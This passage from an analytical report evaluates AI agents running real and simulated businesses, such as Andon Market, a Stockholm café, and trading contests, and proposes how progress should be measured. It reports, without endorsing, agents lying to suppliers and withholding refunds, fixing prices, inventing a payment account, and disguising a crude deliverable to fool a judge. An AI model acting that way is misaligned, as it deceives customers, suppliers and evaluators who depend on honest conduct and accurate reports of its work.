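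Accounts also differ on how much people intervene. Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, writes that the founders handed over control. Luna wrote in its post that nobody had approved its orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards or its changes to the staff schedule. It also wrote that it turned to a "Board" at Andon Labs when a checkout tool broke. But it told Sherwood News that the board had to approve large purchases, changes to opening hours and other major decisions. After a board member made it reconsider its automatic reorders of bottled water, Luna cancelled them because the shop had tap water.

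The SFGate reporter wrote that people had to approve any decision Luna made. This is probably an exaggeration, since a careful reviewer would likely have rejected an order for 1,000 toilet-seat covers. Most likely, Luna makes the routine decisions alone, while Andon Labs handles legal matters, payroll and anything expensive. The clerk who spoke to IEEE Spectrum said it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's instructions, for example when following them would have left the sales floor unattended. Even if the shop made a profit, it would not qualify under Manifold's rule that the AI must make the final decisions itself.

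### Mona's café in Stockholm

In the same month, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona. Mona first ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of just over $21,000. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for food and outdoor seating, hired baristas and opened accounts with wholesalers. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, which carries an Associated Press report, reports that the café made more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. Much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs.

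Press accounts of those weeks conflicted. In mid-May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) celebrated the café's first two weeks, while Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, described an agent driving it out of business. By November, Landymore's view looked more accurate. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days and that the cost of running the model matched or exceeded revenue on many days.

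Mona had trouble ordering food from the start. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and, when the baristas objected, suggested a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that the baristas put such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Mona also bought too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

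Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said that Mona forgot earlier orders because of its limited context window. That could explain the duplicate orders and perhaps the 6,000 napkins, but not the canned tomatoes, which were a bad idea regardless of earlier orders.

Over the summer, Mona stopped ordering pastries and fresh food because the café was throwing away unsold pastries. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) reports that by November, when Mona ran on an OpenAI model, the only food left was a chocolate ball in plastic wrapping. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left.

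An example with invented prices shows the error. A bun costs the café $1.50 and sells for $4, so the café gains $2.50 if it sells and loses $1.50 if it doesn't. Ordering one more bun is worthwhile if its chance of selling is above 37.5%. A café that follows this rule will throw away some buns on many days but still earn more than one that never wastes any.

Mona may have gone wrong because its stock figures included every discarded bun, while nothing recorded the customers who left without buying. The café has a wall telephone for giving Mona feedback, but Kenh14 reports that it only repeated the opening hours.

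### What carries over to an online store

Luna's work with suppliers applies almost unchanged to online selling, where an agent also has to find products, agree terms by email and notice when it is reordering something it doesn't need. Consignment would be especially useful in the $1 million test, because it ties up no money in stock. But an agent that buys at Amazon's retail prices has little chance of reselling the goods there at a profit.

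Overpricing would do more damage online. A visitor to Union Street may pay $48 for a book on impulse, but an online shopper can find it for $25 in seconds. An online store would at least have to display its prices, and it could record how many people viewed a product without buying it, information Mona lacked.

An online agent would avoid the rent and most of the wages, but it would also lose the passers-by. It would have to pay for advertising to replace them, and it could not count on the press coverage that brought curious visitors to both businesses. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except as marketing for Andon Labs. If the publicity is worth more to Andon Labs than the shop loses, the company has little reason to close it, so the shop's survival is not evidence that the business works.

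The losses cannot show how much worse Luna is than a human manager, because Andon Labs has no comparison shop and Johnson told Axios that the staff were not pushing sales. A person running a new boutique with this rent might also lose money in the first five months.

Even without rent and wages, Luna would have lost money, because it earned only about $1,400 a month in gross profit and spent about $4,000 on the model. An online version might need fewer tokens, since it would have no staff to schedule and fewer phone calls to answer. But at a 35% margin, it would need sales of about $11,400 a month to pay the current model bill, nearly three times what Luna sold, even without buying any advertising.

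## Which failures recur across the cases, and why

The table compares the main cases. For most simulations, it gives the best model's average. A dash means the figure is unknown.

| Case | Starting money | Duration | Result | Human help | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 1, simulated vending machine | $500 | Up to 2,000 messages | Net worth of $2,218 | None | Breaking down over a late delivery |
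| Vending-Bench 2, simulated vending machine | $500 | 1 simulated year | Balance of $15,515 | None | Overpaying suppliers |
| Vending-Bench Arena, three rival machines | $500 each | 1 simulated year | Balances of $3,200 to $7,400 | None | Fixing prices, then undercutting |
| CoffeeBench, simulated roaster | $7,000 | 90 simulated days | Net income of $15,925 | None | Pricing too low |
| MerchantBench, simulated online shop | 3,000 yuan (about $400) | 1 simulated year | 59,460 yuan | None | Working less and less |
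| Business Arena, simulated wholesaler | $80,000 | 30 simulated days | $188,488, but 51% of all runs lost money | None | Unsold stock and fines |
| E-Commerce Bench, simulated online shops | 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | 1 simulated year | 1,431,425 yuan, but 10 of 90 runs went bankrupt | None | Running out of cash |
| Project Vend, first office shop | – | About a month | Loss | Buying and restocking | Selling below cost |
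| Project Vend, later office shops | – | Second half of 2025 | Steady weekly profits from October | Checking purchases, stopping bad deals | Believing invented claims |
| Newsroom vending machine | $1,000 | 3 weeks | More than $1,000 in the red | Stocking, changing the model | Giving everything away |
| AI Village, four online stores | No advertising money | 20 days, 31 agent hours | Combined profit of $255 | Identity details, technical help | Struggling with web pages |
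| Saul, health app | $350 | 24 hours | No new revenue, $250.50 left | Setting up accounts | Finding no paying customers |
| Seven online businesses | $300 each | 72 hours | No customers, $1,740 of $2,100 left | Setting up accounts, cancelling invoices | Finding no customers |
| Fifteen online businesses | $1,000 each | 77 hours | Losses of $18 to $503 | – | Finding few customers |
| Andon Market, street shop | $100,000 | First 5 months | About $60,000 left, with some costs probably paid by Andon Labs | Shop staff, payroll, large decisions | Selling far too little to cover the rent |
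| Stockholm café | Just over $21,000 | April to November 2026 | No profit | Baristas | Ordering the wrong amounts of food |

The best simulated businesses multiplied their money, while most live ones lost some of it. The table exaggerates this difference because it shows the best of up to 18 models in a simulation, but whichever model ran a live business. Andon Labs also runs its live trials partly to find faults. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders want to improve their benchmarks by learning what the agent can't handle, rather than to earn a retail margin.

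Most of the failures are of five kinds, and many cases show several of them at once.

### Losing track of facts and commitments

An agent loses track when it stops acting on information it already had, such as a price it has paid or a promise it has made. Luna forgot to schedule staff for its opening day and later forgot a lateness policy that, Stan reports, it had written. Mona repeated orders at the café, and Vendo lost several requests when dozens arrived at once.

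The usual explanation is the limited context window. In E-Commerce Bench, the scaffold deletes the oldest exchanges once the history passes 120,000 tokens, to free 60,000. The agent knows this rule in advance and can keep up to 20 notes that the scaffold never deletes. Fan and colleagues counted 1,495 deletions in 90 runs, yet only 2.1% of the agents' tool calls involved their notes. One model, Qwen3.5-Plus, never wrote any. About a third of the agents' catalogue and supplier searches repeated a search from the same run.

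Forgetting may also have raised the prices agents paid. An agent reordering an item should aim for the lowest price the supplier has already accepted. For 16 of the 18 models, the prices of repeat orders exceeded that lowest price by more than they would have if the agent's own prices had been shuffled into random order. Fan and colleagues cannot tell whether the cause was the deletions, the neglected notes or a general inability to learn during a run.

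Better memory tools can help a great deal. *EcoGym* tested four kinds of added memory in its vending business, and all four raised the results, from $5,676 to between $7,360 and $10,099 for Gemini 3 Flash and from $11,282 to between $13,679 and $18,939 for Gemini 3 Pro. But the two models did best with different kinds, and one kind made Gemini 3 Pro worse at freelance work. A longer context window was less useful. On EcoGym's content platform, Gemini 3 Pro did best when it could see its last 128 steps and got steadily worse as the window grew to 1,024.

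Writing important facts down in plain view also seems to help the agent. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested a counter that the model writes out and reads back at every step. The model kept count, whereas in an earlier experiment by Pai and Xian, models lost track of a round number they had to track implicitly. However, inserting extra blocks of text harmed the counter far more than the model's work on each separate step. A shop agent reads a lot of such text, such as supplier emails and stock lists.

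Notes also preserve mistakes, such as the wrong end date that Qwen3.7-Max recorded in MerchantBench. A scaffold could prevent this error by stating at every turn how many days remain. It could not as easily correct a false theory about customers, such as the one that led Claude Opus 4.8 to cut its range to three products.

Newer models and better scaffolds have reduced this failure but not ended it. Shi and colleagues found that the Hermes scaffold, which includes memory and planning tools, raised final assets across eight models by an average of 53% over the simpler ReAct, and seven of the eight did better with it. But Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes still acted in only 37% of its turns in the last quarter of the year, down from 62% in the first.

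### Giving way to people who ask for favours

The office shops and the newsroom machine show this failure most clearly. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful is partly to blame.

The suspicion is plausible because developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer an answer that grants their request. A favour in an ordinary chat usually costs nothing, but when an agent runs a shop, the owner pays for the favours it grants customers and is usually absent from the conversation.

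Anthropic has not tested this explanation. A direct test would compare two versions of a model that differ only in this training, in the same shop and with the same customers. Claude Opus 4.6 also had such training, but it withheld refunds and lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench, where its instructions told it to do whatever it took to make money. So the training does not make an agent generous in every situation, and the instructions probably matter a lot.

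The negotiations in E-Commerce Bench are harder to interpret. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal. This could mean that agents find it hard to refuse, but most of those deals may have been worth making. Agents could also refuse by abandoning a negotiation, which they did about 11% of the time.

In Project Vend, new instructions and a requirement to research prices helped, but the CEO agent helped little. Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation in either phase, so a shop that had them might do better.

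More recent agents seem firmer with customers. Luna refused to haggle over a hoodie, and Vendo rejected a forged letter, though each faced only one attempt. Luna did tolerate one employee's repeated lateness, possibly out of forgetfulness rather than kindness.

### Trusting false information

An agent can also lose money by reasoning sensibly from false information. Claudius accepted forged board minutes, and Gemini drew a bear for its T-shirt because of invented market news. Agents also act on information they have made up, as Claudius did when it sent customers to a payment account that did not exist.

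In all 90 runs of E-Commerce Bench, agents paid a fraudulent membership fee only three times, but 53% of the money they gave dishonest suppliers went on batches with defective goods. Agents cannot recognise defective goods before they arrive, and no message then tells them which supplier was to blame. They have a tool for tracing returned goods to their supplier, but they have to think to use it.

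Models differ widely in how often they buy from dishonest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 placed an order after 4% of its approaches to such suppliers, compared with 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol ended the year with more than five times as much money as Claude Opus 4.7. Avoiding fraud saves money, but an agent also has to buy enough good stock to grow.

Pan and colleagues used scripted sellers in Business Arena to test the value of checking information. A seller that checked reports of market events before investing ended with $6,600 more than one that followed every rumour, which in turn ended with $17,300 more than one that ignored events. Following every rumour was therefore less costly in that market than ignoring events, but the result might be different in a real shop, where a liar can come back with a bigger request.

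Simple checks outside the model, such as account numbers and human approval of large purchases, work well against some lies. They don't help when the agent has no one to ask or doesn't think to ask. Resident reports that Luna's search for shop staff reached a candidate in Afghanistan, whom one question about location would have ruled out.

The newest models in these tests still trust too easily. For 17 of the 18 models in E-Commerce Bench, dishonest suppliers had a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on, so those agents were not learning to avoid these suppliers.

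### Mishandling software made for people

The AI Village agents missed buttons and misread forms, and Saul lost three hours to a browser problem. These failures almost never happen in the simulations, where an agent sends a structured command, such as a product code and a new price, instead of finding the right box on a web page. In Business Arena, the share of calls that failed ranged from 0.05% to 1.23%, depending on the model.

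The difference suggests that the main difficulty is operating web pages through a screen. A structured tool usually reports what went wrong, while a web page may do nothing when the agent clicks. The agent then has to guess the cause, and a wrong guess can waste hours. Agents did better when a person gave them patient instructions, and they can avoid many of the clicks by using official software interfaces.

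Newer agents are better at this. In the December 2026 trial, all 15 businesses had their own websites after runs of only 77 hours. Logins, payment codes and bot checks cause some of the remaining failures, since they can stop an agent even when it uses the page correctly.

Agents also need to check their results, which the AI Village agents did not do when they published shirts in a single size.

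### Failing to find customers

This failure appears in nearly every live business that had to attract strangers, even Andon Market and the café, which had passers-by. The simulations cannot show it, because a formula sends buyers to any shop with a reasonable offer.

One likely reason is that a lack of customers gives an agent little evidence of what went wrong. An agent that sets a price too low can see the loss in its accounts, but one whose website gets no visitors cannot tell whether the product, the price or the advertising is wrong. Agents in this position often did more of what they could already do, such as writing articles and sending emails, or stopped working.

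Even when agents have good data about demand, they respond to it less than people do. Shi and colleagues gave each MerchantBench shop a monthly score for how popular its products were at that time of year. A score of 80 means the average product on sale had more demand than 80% of the catalogue. The human players' scores rose from 56 in June to above 80 in December and January, while the models made smaller or less consistent gains. In E-Commerce Bench, half of the 18 models used the price-changing tool fewer than three times a year on average, although one use can change many prices.

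An existing audience helped the AI Village stores, and paid advertising may have helped Claude Fable 5.2 to its 11 sales in December, but neither brought in customers at a profit after all costs. The newest models therefore still fail to attract customers profitably. The trials don't prove that they are worse at this than people, since a person with $1,000 and 77 hours might also sell almost nothing.

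### Does a long run have to fail?

If an agent makes the right decision 99% of the time, the probability that it gets 500 decisions in a row right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. According to this compounding argument, even a very reliable agent will almost certainly fail at a long task.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) gives a formula for how long such an agent can continue without a mistake. If the agent makes each decision correctly with probability *p*, it has an even chance of getting ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) decisions right in a row. That is about 69 decisions at 99% reliability and about 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement in reliability makes much longer runs possible. At 99.9%, the chance of 500 correct decisions in a row is 61%. But a year in Vending-Bench 2 takes at least 3,000 messages, and if each contained one decision, the chance of getting them all right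 would be at most 5%.

The formula assumes that reliability stays constant during the run and that a single error ruins the whole task. Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption by giving models a list of words with a number for each, then naming one word at a time and asking for the running total. Most models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake, and accuracy on each step fell as the exercise went on.

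To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more errors the model made at step 100. They call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors is more errors. Larger models handled a long history better but still did worse when it contained their own mistakes.

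Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in their history was wrong. EcoGym also found that reasoning raised the average number of daily users on its content platform, from 1,194 to 1,396 for Gemini 3 Flash.

Many agents in the 2026 trials could reason in this way, so self-conditioning probably explains fewer of their failures than it does for older models. It may still affect them, though, because the Qwen3 models worked out each new answer without relying on their earlier ones, and a shop agent often can't do that once it has lost the original evidence and has only its notes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* also cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

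The second assumption is much less realistic for a business. An agent that sets a price too high can lower it tomorrow, and one that buys bad stock can sell it at a loss and carry on. Survival depends on how often the agent makes a ruinous error. If 1% of decisions are wrong but only one error in a hundred is ruinous, the agent has a 95% chance of surviving 500 decisions and a 74% chance of surviving 3,000.

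Fan and colleagues searched the E-Commerce Bench runs for ten common mistakes, such as accepting a supplier's first price or repeating old research. Every model made at least five of the ten, and models that made fewer kinds of mistakes did not end up with more money. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money despite paying the most in refunds, 1.62 million yuan. Bankruptcy was the only failure that wiped out an agent's capital, and it happened in 10 of the 90 runs.

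Agents can also recover from serious trouble. In one Business Arena run, GPT-5.5 had no cash left on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It stopped the program that had been running the shop, sold off slow-selling products, paused its advertising and raised prices that were too low to cover costs. GPT-5.5 kept its starting money in all ten of its runs.

But some errors leave the agent little time to recover. In E-Commerce Bench, the bank balance went negative in seventeen runs, and ten of those ended in bankruptcy. The agent has no tool for checking how many more days it can stay overdrawn. Keeping more cash is safer but slows growth. The two models that earned the most kept the smallest average reserves of any that never went bankrupt.

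The cost of an ordinary error depends mainly on how long it goes unnoticed. An agent that sells 30 items a day at a $5 loss on each will have lost $450 if it notices after three days, but $9,000 if it notices after two months. In one Business Arena run, MiniMax M2.5 set the same price for each product in every country, and 98 of its 142 orders did not cover their full cost. Routinely comparing each order's revenue with its cost would have exposed the error after the first few sales.

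Models differ in how well they make this connection. In the MerchantBench runs that Shi and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6 Sol traced bad outcomes to the product responsible and replaced it, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its products unchanged after refunds.

### Coherent in simulations, short of customers outside them

The strongest models now mostly stay coherent in simulations. All 90 runs of E-Commerce Bench continued until the end of the year or until bankruptcy, although an agent could have ended its run early if it had stopped using its tools. Profits did not collapse late in the year. Growth slowed after the first quarter and then stayed roughly level. This is a large change from Vending-Bench 1, where agents closed the business over a late delivery. However, agents became less active over time in MerchantBench, which shows that weaker forms of the old problem remain.

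Agents running live businesses are now held back more by a shortage of customers, blocked access and dealings with people than by breakdowns. Even with a perfect memory, an agent would have had trouble paying Andon Market's rent from $4,000 of sales a month. Live agents such as Luna and Mona also lost track of things, but their staff fixed many of the errors. For example, bzh.life reports that Luna scheduled too few people for busy weekends until the team discussed it. The live results therefore probably understate how often an agent would fail on its own.

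The two kinds of trial also differ greatly in length. The simulations test whether an agent can keep going for a year when customers are guaranteed, while the online businesses of 2026 had to find customers within about three days. Neither kind of trial can show whether an agent with enough time and money to build up an online store would be more likely to overcome the shortage of customers or to start losing track of its growing business.

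## How progress should be measured

The money an agent ends with depends on its ability, its starting capital, the size of its market, the help it gets, and luck. A trial meant to measure ability therefore needs a score that adjusts for capital and market size, a record of all help, and enough runs to tell skill from luck.

### Choosing a score

The final balance is easy to check, but it means little without the starting money and the unpaid bills. An owner would care most about net profit after model costs. Those costs matter more in some businesses than in others. In the seven-model live trial, the average model bill was larger than an agent's starting money. In the simulated lemonade stand of *LemonadeBench* (Vyas, 2025), OpenAI's o3 made $13,301 and cost 97 cents to run. Because token prices change, a trial should also publish how many tokens each agent used so that others can recalculate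 the profit later.

The return multiple adjusts for how much money an agent starts with, but like any ratio it can favour small spending. In Business Arena, Pan and colleagues compared two scripted ways of advertising. Small test campaigns added $21.45 of net worth per advertising dollar, while spending without checking the results added $4.94. But the unchecked approach spent almost six times as much, so it added roughly a third more net worth in total.

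Two other scores allow for the size of the market. One is the agent's profit as a share of the best possible profit, and the other compares the agent with a person who has the same tools. They can give a very different picture from the multiple:

| Run | Return multiple | Profit as a share of the reference | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Vending-Bench 2 | 31 | 24% | Andon Labs' rough estimate for a strong human strategy |
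| Qwen3.7-Max, MerchantBench | 20 | 26% | Average of three human beginners |
| o3, LemonadeBench | 14 | 71% | Calculated optimum |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Business Arena | 2.4 | 30% | Best trading program |

Qwen3.7-Max multiplied its money by 20 but made only about a quarter of what beginners made. A percentage of a beginner's result is not directly comparable to a percentage of a calculated optimum, because the beginner's result is easier to match.

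Nobody knows the best possible profit in a live market, so live trials have to compare agents with people. Those people need the same capital, time and tools as the agents. They should also be experienced sellers, since an owner with $100,000 would not normally hand it to a beginner.

### LemonadeBench: scoring against an optimum

In LemonadeBench, a model starts with $1,000 and runs a lemonade stand for 30 simulated days. Each day it orders ingredients and sets the price and opening hours. Lemons spoil after seven days, and each hour open costs $5. The model doesn't see its earlier conversations, but it gets a table of past prices, profits, customer numbers and hours, so the benchmark tests business sense much more than memory.

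The simulator calculates sales for every hour:

cups sold = (50 − 10 × price) × time-of-day factor × random factor

The time-of-day factor ranges from 0.3 at 6 a.m. to 1.5 at noon, and the random factor changes sales by up to 10%. The ingredients for a cup cost about 37 cents. When both factors are 1, the hourly profit before the $5 charge is (50 − 10 × price) × (price − 0.37). This profit is highest at a price of about $2.69, where the stand sells 23.1 cups and makes $53.59.

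Even at 6 a.m. it makes 0.3 × $53.59, or about $16, so it should open for all 15 possible hours. The factors for those hours add up to 13.1. The best profit is therefore 13.1 × $53.59, minus $75 for opening, or $627 a day and $18,811 over 30 days.

Vyas then divides each model's lost profit among six causes. The three largest are running out of stock, setting the wrong price and opening at the wrong hours:

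| Model | Profit | Share of the optimum | Lost by running out | Lost through prices | Lost through opening hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | $13,301 | 70.7% | $363 | $647 | $1,057 |
| o4-mini | $11,195 | 59.5% | $481 | $2,737 | $1,445 |
| GPT-4.1 | $10,890 | 57.9% | $619 | $871 | $2,422 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $5,435 | 28.9% | $1,761 | $8,127 | $277 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $1,191 | 6.3% | $9,004 | $263 | $97 |

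The other three causes are badly timed purchases, spoiled ingredients and leftover stock. Together they never cost a model much more than $100.

The breakdown shows what each model would need to improve. GPT-4.1 mini served the most customers but charged only $1.00 a cup, while GPT-4.1 nano ran out of stock on 29 of the 30 days. o3 was open for only 9.5 hours a day on average. When it considered opening an hour earlier on the last day, it estimated that 10 to 15 more customers would come. At its price of $2.40, the extra hour would have brought in at least $24 and cost $5.

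The six causes explain only about $2,170 of the $5,510 gap between o3 and the optimum. This is probably because Vyas changes one decision at a time. Longer hours, for instance, bring in little unless the stand also has more to sell.

The optimum also assumes that the seller knows the demand formula from the first day. An agent that made nothing for five days while testing prices, and then made no mistakes, would score 83%. Vyas tested only OpenAI models from mid-2025, so the 70.7% is out of date. Vyas also ran each model only once, so small differences, such as o4-mini's $305 lead over GPT-4.1, may be due to chance.

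### Three hundred attempts and one success

Suppose an incompetent agent has a 1% chance of multiplying its money by ten through luck. In 300 independent attempts, there is about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) that at least one succeeds, and on average three will.

A company could produce such a success by running 300 agents and publishing the best result. It could also happen without dishonesty if 300 hobbyists each ran one agent and only the lucky ones wrote about it.

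The 1% is made up, and the real figure could be much higher for an agent that gambles. A fair bet that pays ten times the stake wins 10% of the time. If every agent staked all its money on one such bet, 29 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. Suleyman's 2023 wording limits gambling by requiring sales on a retail platform, but the January 2026 wording does not.

Outsiders can allow for luck only if they know how many attempts there were. Anyone running a trial should therefore register every attempt in advance with an independent body, listing the model, scaffold, starting money, scoring method and end date. They should then publish every result, including those of abandoned runs. Registration also stops them from choosing a flattering scoring method or end date afterwards.

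### Alpha Arena: trading results that look like chance

Alpha Arena is a live trading contest between language models, run by the start-up Nof1. Its first season ran from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the set-up. Six models each received $10,000 to trade six cryptocurrencies on the Hyperliquid exchange. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, and decided whether to open, hold or close a position. It did not receive news or a record of its earlier decisions.

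The models could bet on rising or falling prices with leverage, so a position could be much larger than the money in the account. In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,300 and bought bitcoin worth about $67,000. The price rose 2.75% in less than 16 hours, and the model made about $1,840, or 18% of its account. With so much leverage, small price movements can decide which model wins.

Four of the six models lost money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances from Nof1's founder:

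| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

ForkLog adds that the figures on the contest's website were even worse.

On 27 October, a week before the contest ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025), a blog post, compares this with simulated traders that bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and frequency. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had done by then. If six such traders were independent, the chance that at least one would do this well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The chance for the six models was probably somewhat lower, because they all traded the same coins and their results tended to move together. The final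 results were no better than random trading either.

Nof1 had warned that early success in its contest might be luck and that one short season could not identify the best model. If it had stopped the contest on 27 October, it could have reported that two models had doubled their money in under ten days.

The next round is somewhat better evidence of skill. A Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes four two-week contests in which eight models traded US technology shares. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) quotes the founder as saying that Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests, with an average gain of 12%.

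If both reports describe the same round, as they seem to, Grok had four of the six profitable results. If those six had been spread at random among the 32 results, the chance of at least one model getting four would be about 1 in 300. But the contests probably took place during the same two weeks. A model whose trading style happened to suit those weeks could profit in all four, so Grok's four results may be little more evidence than one.

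Rankings in other trials only partly match Alpha Arena's. The University of Hong Kong reports that in its six weeks of live trading, a Qwen model again came first, with a gain of nearly 10%. But DeepSeek, which came second in Alpha Arena's first season, came last with a loss of 15.1%. The two trials also used different versions of the models.

The median result of a contest is more informative than the winning result, because every contest has a winner. ThinkAdvisor cites the blog Flat Circle's count of 11 trading contests. In every contest at least one model made money, but the median model made money in only two.

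### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on how large a difference the trial has to detect. In Business Arena, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged about $19,600 more than GPT-5.6 Sol over ten runs each. The standard deviations were $66,641 for Gemini and $47,185 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so researchers would need about 140 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. GPT-5.5 averaged $71,000 less than Gemini and its results varied less, so eight or nine runs of each would be enough to detect that difference.

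Pan and colleagues also repeatedly split each model's ten runs at random into two groups of five. Both groups produced the same top three models in 98.7% of the splits. Ten runs are therefore enough to identify the top three models but not their exact order. This result applies only to the one simulated market they used.

Researchers can also save a simulated run and continue it several times from the same point with different models or decisions. This removes the effect of earlier luck, but is impossible with real customers.

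A live trial can include only a few runs because each one costs money and takes months. If the chance of passing by luck is 1%, two or more passes in ten attempts would happen by luck only 0.4% of the time, so two passes would be strong evidence of skill. If that chance is 10%, two or more would happen by luck 26% of the time, and it would take four passes to provide nearly as strong evidence. Ten failures would not prove that the agent is incapable, because an agent that succeeds 25% of the time still has a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

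### Recording help, publicity and misconduct

People helped the agent in nearly every live trial. A useful record would include what each person did, how long it took, and whether the agent had asked for the help. It would also separate legal formalities, physical work and technical repairs from business advice and decisions. The business should pay for people's time at a normal wage.

Preparation before a trial also counts as help. Nof1 did not intervene during the first season, but it had already rewritten the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades, because in test runs the models had traded too often and lost their small gains to fees. It had also reversed the order of the price data because several models had misread it. These changes were reasonable, but they meant that people supplied part of the trading strategy. Organizers should publish the final instructions and leave them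 unchanged until the trial ends.

Publicity brings in customers who want to support or watch an experiment, and Tekofsky attributes the fall in AI Village's charity donations mainly to a smaller audience. An organiser can reduce this effect by using ordinary brand names and not announcing the trial until it is over. The shop can still tell customers they are dealing with an AI without mentioning the experiment. If the press finds out anyway, the auditor can separately report orders from people who came through the coverage.

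A run that involves misconduct should count as a failure, however much money it makes. Business Arena penalizes violations only by subtracting fines from the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first despite its violations, and Claude Fable 5 came third without any fines. Fable 5 might have come first if a single illegal sale had disqualified a run, but the published averages don't show how many of Gemini's runs were free of violations.

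The registered rules should list what leads to disqualification, such as fraud, price fixing or invoices for work nobody ordered. If the agent charges a wrong price, then corrects it and refunds the customer, that should not disqualify the run. The published results should still include disqualified runs and their balances, because they show how much money an agent can make by cheating.

### Time horizons and freelance projects

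Some benchmarks measure what work agents can do but not whether they make money. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, gives models tasks, mainly in software, and records how long skilled people need for them. It then estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. By May 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

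Running a shop full-time for three months takes about 520 hours, but the work consists of many short tasks, so a model with a 16-hour time horizon could do it well. It could also fail because nobody visits the shop. We can't predict which from the time horizon, because METR's tasks don't include finding customers.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work, since it consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* lists 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

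The best rate was 2.5% when the index was released. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, followed by 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Part of the rise is due to better scaffolds rather than better models.

With 240 projects, luck matters much less than with a single business. Fable 5's rate corresponds to 38 successes and has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The human judges are also hard to replace, because an automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, nearly three times the rate from human judges. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude 3D model, a trick that a judge notices only by opening the model.

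The index also casts doubt on time horizons as a general measure, because agents did not succeed less often on projects that had taken people longer. They finished some long coding and digital art jobs in minutes but failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

A high automation rate would not guarantee a profit. The average project is worth $600, so an agent that succeeds at 15.8% of them earns about $95 per attempt, if the projects it completes are of average value. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. An agent that spent the full $150 every time would lose money, although a sensible agent would accept only the kinds of work it does well.

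Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the index and two similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The client already exists and has written down what they want. In the $1 million test, the agent has to find out what people want and persuade them to pay. Task-based scores are therefore best for checking whether an agent has the skills a business needs, while scores based on money made are best for checking whether it can combine those skills profitably.

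### A protocol for the $1 million test

A fair version of the test could use ten agents and ten experienced sellers, each with $100,000 and six months to trade. The agents would all run on the same model and scaffold, which would stay the same throughout the trial. The sellers could use ordinary software, but not an agent that makes decisions for them. A seller's pay would count as a cost, just as an agent's model bill would.

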